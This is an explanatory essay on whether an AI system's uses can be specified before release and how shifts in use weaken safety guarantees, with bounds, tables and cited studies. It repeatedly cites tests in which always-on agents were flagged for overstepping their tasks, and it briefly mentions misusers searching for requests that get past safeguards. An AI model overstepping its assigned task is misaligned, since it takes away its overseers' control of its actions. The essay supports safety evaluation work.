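# How capability gains change what AI systems are used for, and whether uses can be specified before release

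## The argument that new capabilities outrun any list of uses

A use specification is a statement, made before an AI system's release, of what the system will be used for, by whom and under what conditions. Developers write these specifications for their customers, evaluators use them to choose what to test, and regulators attach legal duties to them. They are hard to write for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the same model can draft a letter, repair a program and plan a week of meals.

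Some people think that specifying an AI system's uses before release is nearly hopeless. They argue that every capability gain (an increase in what a model can do, or in how reliably it does it) creates uses that nobody had written down, so the specification goes out of date. The usual examples are coding agents, which write and run software on their own; computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard; and tool connections, which let a model use outside software or data.

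### Where specifications appear

The most familiar place to list a model's uses is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed the format, includes an intended-use section that covers primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. One of its sample exclusions is text shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Recent cards are much less specific. The equivalent section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) recommends the model for applications that need agentic performance, advanced coding, long context or multimodal understanding, or algorithmic development, and refers readers to a policy on prohibited uses.

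Other specifications are implicit. An evaluator who picks test tasks is guessing how the system will be used, even if no one writes the guess down. In a 2026 system card, the longer safety report that accompanies a major model, Anthropic groups its tests of how well agents resist adaptive attackers into coding, computer use and browser use. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, specifies use through its assumptions about who has access, which tools the system can reach and who monitors it.

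A newer approach draws its specification of uses from past conversations, so nobody has to imagine the uses in advance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a procedure that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has the unreleased model answer instead, and counts how often it misbehaves. The method assumes that people will use the new model for roughly the same things as the old one.

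### Why a guarantee depends on the specification

A guarantee here means a claim that failures stay below a stated rate for a stated mix of uses, where the mix is the share of total use that each kind of task makes up.

An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of "dots", which are always-on agents (AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by sending email). OpenAI gave each agent a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, and often changed the agent's permissions without announcing the change. The agent was flagged for overstepping its task in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe breach in either group.

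Suppose an evaluator expects nine episodes in ten to be short. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 8.6% plus 0.1 × 19.7%, or 9.7%, so she announces that fewer than one episode in ten will go wrong. But customers like the agent and leave it running, and the proportions reverse. The failure rate is now 18.6%. The model hasn't changed and both of her measurements are still correct, but her claim is off by a factor of nearly two because it assumed the original mix of episodes.

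Developers acknowledge this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's replay method, describes its forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution". It lists new applications, world events, third-party tools, privacy updates and the seasons among the things that could change the traffic. Most of these have nothing to do with a model becoming more capable. But the paper also addresses the kind of change that the argument about capability starts from, warning that the method's good results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that it is robust to a step-change in what a model lets its users do.

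### The argument in premises

1. Capability rises in jumps. (Empirical.)
2. A jump makes possible some uses that were impossible before, or not worth the trouble. (Largely conceptual: nobody can rely on a model for work it cannot do. How many uses a particular jump opens is empirical.)
3. Users find these uses after release. (Empirical.)
4. Nobody had listed them, and so nobody had tested them. (Empirical, though the answer turns partly on how the list is worded.)
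5. Therefore the specification no longer describes use, and a guarantee that rests on it has lost its support. (Conceptual: this is meant to follow from the other four and from what a guarantee is.)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes claims close to premises 2 and 4. It says that developers may not foresee every application, that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system can do, and that evidence from one configuration may leave questions open about another. It concludes that evaluation should be based on the actual deployment, not on a general description of the model, which is a more modest claim than premise 5.

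Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. The developer often finds a new use first because it builds the product. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and added the appendix on dots, with new tests for long-running work, on September 29. In a sense, the original card had gone out of date in under four weeks, but OpenAI knew this and amended it. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities, so the change came from a new product feature on an unchanged model, not from a capability gain.

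The larger gap is between premises 4 and 5. Uses that nobody had listed could make up half of all traffic or one conversation in a million, and they would weaken a guarantee far more in the first case. People usually make the argument without saying how common such uses are.

### An early version: Ganguli and colleagues, 2022

Much of the argument goes back to Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, written at Anthropic before ChatGPT existed. They argued that large models' overall performance is predictable but their specific abilities are not. A model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). But accuracy on three-digit addition rose abruptly, from less than 1% in versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters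 to 8% in a version with 13 billion and 80% in the full model, with 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

They then turned from abilities to uses. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. The researchers also tested their own models on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should perform. Their largest model reached 63% accuracy, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score built for the purpose, and showed similar racial bias. They concluded that people can adapt such models, with little effort, to "purposes not anticipated by their creators".

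That supports premises 1 and 2 well for the models of the time. Its only example for premise 3 is one game, and it doesn't measure how much of total use the surprises accounted for. Ganguli and colleagues also make a point in the same paper that weighs against the argument. They write that nobody can predict which applications will flourish, but developers can still invest with some confidence because the returns depend on broad averages.

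Predictions of specific abilities have since improved. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted a newly released model's benchmark scores from a few of its other scores and the records of older models. For eight models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known score and 0.5 to 3.7 points with ten. This weakens the claim that specific abilities are unpredictable, at least once a developer has the finished model. It gives little reason to think that uses can be predicted, because every benchmark tests a task that someone had already thought of.

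### Three changes that the argument runs together

"Use has changed" can mean at least three things, and they do different damage.

Reweighting is a change in the shares of uses that were already in the specification. In a 2026 report from its Economic Index, which tracks what people do with Claude, Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. This counts as reweighting because anyone could have listed tax questions in advance. An evaluator who has tested every listed use can correct for reweighting by averaging the old results with the new shares as weights.

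A new way of doing a listed task is harder to see. In the same report, the median chat session that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. The task would be listed as "blog post" in both cases. But in the chat a person reads and corrects a dozen drafts, so a failure rate measured there may not hold when nobody checks the work until the end. Anthropic rated how much autonomy users gave the model in each setting. It attributed about two thirds of the gap to people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest to different kinds of output. The gap persisted when both products ran on the same model, which again suggests that the product matters more here than the model's capability.

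A use is unlisted if the specification gave it no probability and nobody tested the system for it. AI Dungeon is an example under a specification written by the game company, but probably not under one written by OpenAI for GPT-3 as a whole, because open-ended conversation was an obvious use of GPT-3. An unlisted use has no earlier test results to re-average.

### Obsolete or imprecise

A specification is imprecise if it gets details wrong but its error stays within a bound that someone could have stated before release. It is obsolete if nobody can use it to derive an informative bound on later failures. A failure rate of at most 100% is not an informative bound, because it always holds.

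The evaluator with the always-on agents shows the difference between an imprecise specification and an obsolete one. If customers only give the agents short or long episodes of the kinds she tested, the flag rate will be between 8.6% and 19.7% whatever the mix, leaving sampling error aside. If she had promised "at most 20%", no change in the mix could have proved her wrong, and her specification would only have been imprecise. But if customers start chaining fifty tasks, she has no measurements of those episodes, and their flag rate could be anything. She can still set an upper limit on the overall rate if she has good reason to think that such chains will stay under, say, 2% of episodes, because even if every one of them is flagged, the total cannot exceed about 21.3%. If she has no good reason to assume any such cap, the specification is obsolete.

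The lower the promised failure rate, the tighter the cap on untested use must be. If 2% of use is untested, that barely affects a promised failure rate of 20%, but it invalidates a promise of one failure in 100,000. Promises about severe harm tend to be of the second kind, so the same specification can be imprecise for everyday errors and obsolete for catastrophes. Deciding whether a specification is imprecise or obsolete therefore requires evidence of how large a share unlisted uses take after release, whether anyone could have capped that share beforehand, and whether failure rates hold up when people do listed tasks in new ways.

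Whether new capabilities outrun a list of uses can depend on how finely the list describes those uses. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* leaves this open, allowing uses to be "as broadly or narrowly defined as the developers intend". Almost every conversation is a new use if the descriptions are narrow enough, and no use is ever unlisted if they are broad enough. For example, Google DeepMind's four headings for Gemini 3 Pro reappear almost word for word in the company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for the next model in the series, and it is difficult to think of a coding agent that "advanced coding" would not cover.

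The broad list still holds as capabilities grow, but it gives very little information about failure. Five intervening tasks and ten would both fall under "agentic performance", even though the flag rate more than doubles between them. A sensible list is detailed enough that the failure rate is roughly constant within each category, though finding that level of detail takes separate testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a task may be unfamiliar to the user and still closely resemble material from the model's training. A task's novelty to the user is therefore weak evidence that old test results no longer apply.

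### The case that needs change slowly

The opposing view is that people use AI to meet needs that predate it and mostly don't depend on it. In Anthropic's hourly data, requests for news peak at 7 a.m., recipe requests are 2.3 times their average at 6 p.m., and people ask for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. People most often come away with explanations, documents and guidance, which they had long sought from libraries, colleagues and relatives. On this view, a better model mostly does the same tasks better, so a list of uses based on people's needs, rather than on what the current model can do, will stay accurate as models improve.

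There is also direct evidence for this. Williams and colleagues split the error in their forecasts for GPT-5.4 into a part caused by imperfect simulation and a part caused by changes in users' prompts since GPT-5.2. Their worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the change in prompts would still have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5. That much error is tolerable in a promise about everyday misbehaviour. However, the data come from ChatGPT conversations and exclude business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and traffic from outside software, where one would look first for new uses.

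The view is more convincing about what people want than about how they get it. Anthropic reports that most use of Claude was conversational a year earlier, but that sessions now increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks. It says it had to change how it measures use because chat transcripts no longer fully capture what people do. A list of needs written in 2025 would require little correction, but safety tests run only in chat would cover a shrinking part of the work.

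## What a change in use does to a safety guarantee

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They call the mix of ways a program is used its operational profile, and *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) describes the exact profile as difficult or even impossible to know before release. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to language models and uses an old study of nine IBM products to show why the profile matters. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure on average only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. But these intervals depend on how customers use the product. If they start using the command that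 triggers one of the rare faults a thousand times as often, that fault will cause a failure every five years instead of every 5,000, even with no change to the code.

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on a mix of uses P, where P(x) is the share of use x, and the system fails on use x with probability f(x). The measured failure rate R(P) is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all uses. After release, the mix becomes Q, and the failure rate becomes R(Q), the sum of Q(x) × f(x).

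The bounds below allow the shares to change but hold f(x) fixed, so they apply to one model in one configuration. Published guarantees for language models have the same limit. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a certificate for models that grade other models' answers for safety. The certificate covers one answering model, one set of sampling settings, one system prompt and one distribution of prompts. That distribution can consist entirely of attempts to trick the model, but if it changes, the developer must recompute the certificate on a labelled sample from the new distribution. Recomputing takes little work once that sample exists, but the sample does not exist before release.

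### When every use is on the list

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the total share gained by the uses that grew. The other uses must have lost the same amount. In the worst case, all the gains go to uses on which the system always fails, and all the losses come from uses on which it never fails. So the failure rate can't rise by more than the distance:

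R(Q) ≤ R + TV(P, Q)

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much a guarantee can weaken when the problems change, for software that decides when to stop searching for a better solution. If the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α on the original problems, it holds with probability at least 1 − α − ρ on problems whose distribution is within total variation distance ρ of the original.

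For the always-on agents of the previous section, 80% of episodes moved from the short kind to the long kind, so the bound allows the flag rate to rise by 80 percentage points. It rose by 8.9 points, because the rates for short and long episodes differ by only 11.1 points (0.8 × 11.1 = 8.9). An evaluator who knows the highest and lowest failure rates on the list can always tighten the bound this way. Without that knowledge, the bound is of little use for rare failures. If R is 0.0001 and 1% of use moves, the bound is 0.0101, about a hundred times the measured rate.

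Rare failures call for a ratio instead. Suppose that no use grows by more than a factor w, so that Q(x) ≤ w × P(x) for every x. Then no term in the sum grows by more than a factor w either, and

R(Q) ≤ w × R

With R = 0.0001 and w = 5, the new rate is at most 0.0005. The eightfold rise in tax questions before the US filing deadline would take the rate no higher than 0.0008, provided that no other use grew faster. A use that already makes up a quarter of the total can at most quadruple its share, so large values of w must come from uses that were rare during testing, which an evaluator who samples from P will have tested least.

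A developer can avoid most of this problem by making a separate guarantee for each category. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) compared the two approaches on eleven models making accept-or-reject decisions, with a 5% limit on an error measure called disagreement. A certificate for the average case failed when the proportion of rejections changed, and the worst model's rate was between 5.7% and 9.5% at every proportion tested. Separate certificates for acceptances and rejections held at every proportion, with the worst model's rates between 2.7% and 3.9%. They held because the models' behavior within each category stayed the same, and the method depends on that assumption.

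If the new shares are known, the evaluator needs no bound and can reweight the old results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes. Reweighting doesn't help when the failure rates themselves have changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested both situations on systems that may decline to answer. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, an old policy's precision (the share of its accepted answers that were right) fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought it back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the inputs stayed the same and the correct outcomes changed, the weights contained no information about the change. After a 5% change, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision but roughly halved the share of requests answered. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system declined every request.

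The blog post written by an agent is closer to the second situation: its share may not have moved, but f(x) may have.

### Adding uses that nobody listed

An unlisted use has P(x) = 0, so no finite w covers it. The remedy is to split Q in two. Let m be the share of all later use that is unlisted, let r be the failure rate on that part, and let w now compare shares within the listed part only. Then

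R(Q) ≤ (1 − m) × w × R + m × r

With the same numbers as before, R = 0.0001 and w = 5, consider the case where 2% of use is unlisted. Nobody has tested that use, so r could be as high as 1. The bound is then 0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.0205, which is about 200 times the certified rate. Nearly all of it comes from the unlisted use.

Now suppose the developer has promised a failure rate of at most 0.001. Setting the bound equal to that target and solving for m gives

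m = (0.001 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0005

Unlisted uses may take up one conversation in 2,000. This is a very strict condition, but it depends heavily on r:

| Share of unlisted use (m) | Bound if r = 1 | Bound if r = 0.1 | Bound if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 2% | 0.0205 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| 5% | 0.0505 | 0.0055 | 0.0010 |

If the developer has good reason to think that the system fails on no more than 1% of unlisted uses, the allowed share of such uses rises from 0.05% to about 5%. So evidence about r, the failure rate on unlisted uses, can support the promise as much as evidence about m, the share of uses that are unlisted. Evidence about r might come from testing the model on deliberately odd tasks, or from safeguards that work whatever the task, such as a block on sending money.

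Setting r = 1 is far too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, since a model that handles thousands of listed tasks won't fail at every new one. It is more realistic for deliberate misuse, because people who misuse a system look for requests that get past its safeguards and then repeat them.

More testing on P doesn't help with either number. Showing at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.0001 takes about 77,000 randomly drawn tests if the true rate is half that, according to the sample-size formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. All of those tests would come from listed uses, so the second term of the bound would stay the same.

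Statisticians have studied the same split since the 1960s as Huber's contamination model, in which most data come from a known source and a small share could come from anywhere. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses the split to divide a system's accuracy into a part for situations with enough data and a part for those without. The bound is tight, because the failure rate reaches it if every listed use that can fail grows by the full factor w and the system fails on every unlisted use. Improving the bound therefore requires knowing more about m, r or w.

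### Guarantees that cover a range of mixes

Since nobody knows Q in advance, a developer might promise a maximum failure rate for every mix reasonably close to P. This method is called distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on newsvendors who know only the mean and variance of demand. An evaluator chooses a distance measure and a radius, then finds the mix within that radius of P that has the highest failure rate. If that rate is acceptable, so are all the others. At radius zero, the result is the original test average. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that for one common distance measure, a large enough radius includes every possible scenario, so the result depends only on the worst one.

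Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, did something similar for three language models that vote on which hazard statements a European regulator lists for a chemical. They divided chemicals into those with one statement and those with several. When they fixed the share of single-statement chemicals at 20%, the estimated failure rate was between 3.6% and 6.2%. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Not knowing the mix therefore added less uncertainty than testing only nine chemicals did. This is encouraging for reweighting, but the calculation can't account for a third category.

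Whether a robust guarantee covers unlisted uses depends on how it measures the distance between the original mix of uses, P, and the new mix, Q. A popular measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of Q(x) × log(Q(x)/P(x)). When the always-on agents go from nine short episodes in ten to nine long ones in ten, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the only change is that one conversation in a million is of an unlisted kind, the divergence is infinite, because P(x) is zero for that kind. The total variation distance is 0.8 for the first change and 0.000001 for the second.

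A Kullback-Leibler guarantee of any radius excludes every mix of uses that contains an unlisted one. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) both give this as a reason to prefer another measure. A developer could truthfully advertise a guarantee that holds under enormous changes in use, but it would cease to apply the first time a customer used the system in an unlisted way.

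The alternative they recommend, the Wasserstein distance, also counts how far each share of use has to move. If 2% of use moves to something very similar, the distance is small, whether or not the new use was on the list. To bound the failure rate, an evaluator needs to know how quickly failures can increase as uses become less similar. If the failure rate changes by at most L per unit of distance, then a shift within a Wasserstein radius of ρ adds at most L × ρ to it. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a model's average loss, again assuming that the right answer to each input stays the same.

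The always-on agents illustrate this if we measure similarity only by the number of intervening tasks. The flag rate rose from 8.6% at five tasks to 19.7% at ten, or 2.22 points per task. If it never rises faster than that, and 2% of episodes go from ten tasks to fifteen, the overall rate increases by at most 0.02 × 5 × 2.22, or 0.22 points. Without the assumption about the slope, the limit would be 1.6 points, since all of those episodes might be flagged. But if the same 2% go from ten tasks to fifty, the slope allows a flag rate above 100%, so the assumption doesn't lower the limit. The Wasserstein distance therefore helps when new uses are close to old ones, but the slope is a guess based on two measurements.

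For language models, it is also unclear what "close" should mean. "Draft an email to the client" and "send an email to the client" differ by one word, but only the second can go wrong in a way that can't be undone. Zhao points out that rewording a request can change a model's behaviour even when the task stays the same.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, give a practical reason for doubt. They compared small models trained on one set of real ChatGPT prompts with models trained on prompts from the target setting. By their main measure of textual similarity, prompts differed slightly more between time periods than between user groups. Yet the first models lost 44% of comparisons across time and 88% across user groups. Some of this gap probably comes from the design, because the rival models in the time comparison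 were trained partly on prompts from the same early months. The comparisons also measure which answer another model preferred, not how often the models failed. Still, anyone who set a radius from textual similarity alone would have expected the two changes to do about equal harm.

### What could justify a radius

The standard justification is statistical. An evaluator has only a sample of P, so she picks a radius large enough to contain the true P with, say, 95% confidence. An earlier review, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), gives a radius of about 3.84 divided by the number of observations for one family of distances. With a million logged conversations, the radius is 0.0000038. If one kind of use then grows from 10% to 12% of the total, the chi-squared distance to the new mix is more than a thousand times that radius.

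The rule correctly accounts for sampling error, the difference between a sample and its source, which shrinks as the sample grows. A change in how people use the system after release causes a different kind of error, which more logs from before the release don't reduce.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* requires that the radius be "provided by design or by a validated estimator". Providing it by design would mean enforcing it, for example by blocking any request that doesn't match a listed category. The developer then controls m directly, but turns away some legitimate customers and depends on a filter that makes mistakes. An estimator could measure how far the mix of uses moved at each past release and take the largest value, plus a margin. This is reasonable for reweighting if there are many past releases and the next one resembles them. It is weakest for releases whose new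 capabilities change what people use the system for.

A developer can also promise a looser limit than the system needs. *CARE* (2026) sets thresholds for catching omissions in medical summaries, with a limit of 15%. Its formal guarantee applies only if later documents come from the same source as the calibration documents. But the system had been running well below the limit, so when thresholds from one dataset were applied to another, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within it and the other reached 15.5%. A margin this large would allow for a lot of reweighting, but a limit of 0.001 leaves almost no margin.

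### When the release itself changes the mix

So far Q has been whatever comes after P. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the case in which the model causes the change. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use, so each possible model has its own Q.

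Their main assumption is that similar models produce similar data. Formally, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

where W is the Wasserstein distance and the right-hand side is ε times the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. A small ε means that people respond only mildly to changes in the model.

Suppose a developer releases a model, collects the resulting data, trains the best model for those data, releases that one, and keeps repeating the cycle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the gap between any two starting models by at most ε × β/γ. Here β limits how abruptly the training loss responds to changes in the model or the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. If ε is less than γ/β, the gap shrinks every round and the process settles on a single model. If ε is half of γ/β, the gap at least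 halves each round and is less than a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds.

The final model is the best one for the mix of data that its own use produces. This is useful, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because the best available model may still fail often and the theorem sets no limit on failures during the rounds before the process settles. Large language models don't meet the theorem's requirement of a single, sharply curved minimum. The theorem also requires D(θ) to stay fixed, so that the same model would attract the same use in its first week and its fiftieth. That assumption fails when people are still discovering what a model can do, even if the model never changes.

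A use that appears at a threshold breaks the sensitivity condition. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if θ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Models at 0.499 and 0.501 are only 0.002 apart, but their data are 1 apart, so ε would have to be at least 500. The required ε grows without limit as the models move closer together on opposite sides of 0.5. Retraining in this example never settles and alternates between 1 and 0. The condition would fail in the same way if customers handed over a type of job only once an agent could finish it more than half the time, because two almost identical models on either side of that line would have different mixes of use. Real customers have different thresholds, so the mix would probably change steeply but continuously, with a finite ε that may still be too large.

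The mix of uses could still settle. In the paper's example, each retraining pushes the model back across a capability threshold. But developers rarely make a model worse at a job that customers have started paying for, so a model usually crosses such a threshold only once. The mix could then stabilize and the developer could test the model again, though there would be no guarantee during the transition.

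*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) showed that retraining can settle even if a model very strongly influences what it predicts, as long as part of what it predicts doesn't depend on the model. If clicks on a website are 90% due to the ranking and 10% due to the quality of the item, suitably adjusted retraining eventually ranks by quality. Hardt extends the result to language models trained partly on their own output. The shares of different inputs may change in any way, because the best answer to one question doesn't depend on how often people ask another. But every input must keep a share above zero and no new inputs may appear, so the theorem rules out unlisted uses by assumption.

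### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The worked bound needs a value for m. I. J. Good published a method for estimating one in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The method divides the number of kinds that occur exactly once in a log by the total number of observations. The result estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet in the log. The reasoning is that each kind seen once would have been new if its one appearance had come last. If 200 kinds of use appear exactly once among 10,000 conversations, the estimate is 2%.

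*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a limit on the error of this estimate. For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the limit is about 5 percentage points, so the true figure could be 7% instead of 2%. Reducing the limit to 0.05 points, the size of m that the target of 0.001 allowed, would take a log of about 100 million conversations. The largest AI companies have that many, but a hospital or a bank testing its own assistant does not.

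The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of situation. Pal and colleagues extended the method to cover situations with too few examples as well as unseen ones, and applied it to data from wearable motion sensors and from 275 hospital admissions. In both cases, with finely drawn categories, about 95% of the total fell in situations with fewer than five examples. They take this agreement as a sign that the problem is general, but a simpler explanation is that any small dataset will look mostly unexplored if the categories are narrow enough. For one of the sensor datasets, finer descriptions alone raised the number of situations from 14 to 78.

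Recent work on language models uses the method in cases where the source is fixed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies it to facts that occur once in training data. *Forking* (2026) applies it to continuations of a given text, and describes the underlying identity as valid "for a fixed context". *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses it to judge how much remains to be found by repeated sampling from a declared procedure.

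A capability gain changes the source of requests. Suppose that a developer's log gives an estimate of 0.05%, just small enough to support a promise of 0.1%. The next model can run a week-long software project, and 2% of use moves to projects of that kind. If nobody asked the old model for such projects, these requests had almost no chance of entering the log, and more logging would not have changed the estimate. The bound rises from 0.1% to 2.05%, and nothing in the log would have shown this in advance.

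The old log still has some value, because people often ask for things that a model can't yet do. If customers had been requesting week-long projects and getting poor results, that use would already be in the log, and the release would only have increased its share. Good-Turing estimation works again once the new model has been in use for a while. A developer who releases the model to a small group first can count the new kinds of use before releasing it to everyone, though early customers may not want the same things as later ones.

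## Why gradual gains in ability can open uses suddenly

Perdomo and colleagues' sensitivity condition fails if customers start delegating a job when models reach a threshold of ability. Such thresholds can arise even though models mostly improve gradually, because small errors compound over a long task and users have to decide either to delegate a job or to keep it.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. The model then completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the task it can finish half the time about ten times as long.

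| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, tests of single steps would show little difference, but its success rate on a hundred-step task would rise from about 37% to about 90%.

This rise is steep but still gradual. The error rate per step has to fall by a factor of about 22 for the success rate on a given task to go from 10% to 90%. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace on software benchmarks, that fall takes about a year and a half. A single release that doubles the length raises the success rate on any one task by at most 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%. Compounding alone would therefore give a developer some warning if she is measuring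 the right task.

The formula also applies only if mistakes go uncorrected. If an agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate has the same effect as a 0.1% error rate, and the agent can complete tasks ten times as long with no change in p. A developer can sometimes achieve this with a better tool, such as one that runs tests after every edit. So a new product feature can move a task past a threshold just as a capability gain can.

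### Whether the error rate stays constant

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured compounding on a task that requires no planning or background knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

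Accuracy therefore fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no errors in the history, models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that long inputs alone reduce accuracy. Models did worse still as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were just as prone to it, but models that reason in writing before they answer were not.

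The reasoning models also handled much longer tasks within a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet, the runner-up, managed 432. If every step were equally likely to fail, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.97% and 99.84% per step, so a difference of an eighth of a percentage point would account for a fivefold difference in length. People don't need a language model to add up numbers, so the experiment is better evidence of how reliability scales than of which uses will open.

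The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of how AI agents perform on software tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model predicts that the agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks one sixty-ninth as long.

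Later analyses cast doubt on whether an agent's risk of failure is constant during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) recounts that Fergus Hamilton fitted more flexible curves and found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on. Ord agreed in February 2026, writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

Zhao objects that a curve drawn across many different tasks can't show what happens within any one of them. Suppose an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 49% on one-hour tasks and 46% on two-hour tasks. The risk of failure per minute appears to drop sharply after the first hour, although it is constant within each task. This happens because the agent has by then failed nearly all tasks of the first kind, so nearly all its successes come from the second.

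Zhao's own method compares repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in an older set of results, it gave evidence against a falling risk. In a newer set, the result depended on how the human times were obtained. The method relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation, so the finding needs an independent check. The objection to inferring a falling risk from the curve doesn't depend on this finding.

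Tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in how reliably an AI system completes them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A company whose jobs resemble the tasks the agent always completed could have delegated them while the average success rate still looked poor, but one whose jobs resemble the tasks it always failed would gain nothing by trying again.

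### When delegation pays

A rational user delegates a job when the expected saving exceeds the cost of running the agent, checking its work and repairing the damage when it fails. Let V be the saving from a finished job and q the probability of success. Delegation pays when

q × V > run + check + (1 − q) × repair

which means that q has to exceed (run + check + repair) / (V + repair).

Suppose a hundred-step job saves a user $100 if an agent completes it successfully. Running the agent costs $5, checking its work costs $15 and cleaning up after a failure costs $40. The break-even success rate is 60/140, or 43%. At 99.0% accuracy per step, the agent succeeds 37% of the time and the user loses about $9 per job. At 99.3%, it succeeds 50% of the time and she gains about $9. If she has a thousand such jobs a month, an improvement of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy per step takes her from delegating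 none to delegating all.

Changing the costs moves the break-even point a long way, even when the length and value of the job stay the same:

| Invented job | Check | Repair | Success rate needed | Accuracy needed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with automatic tests | $1 | $40 | 33% | 98.9% |
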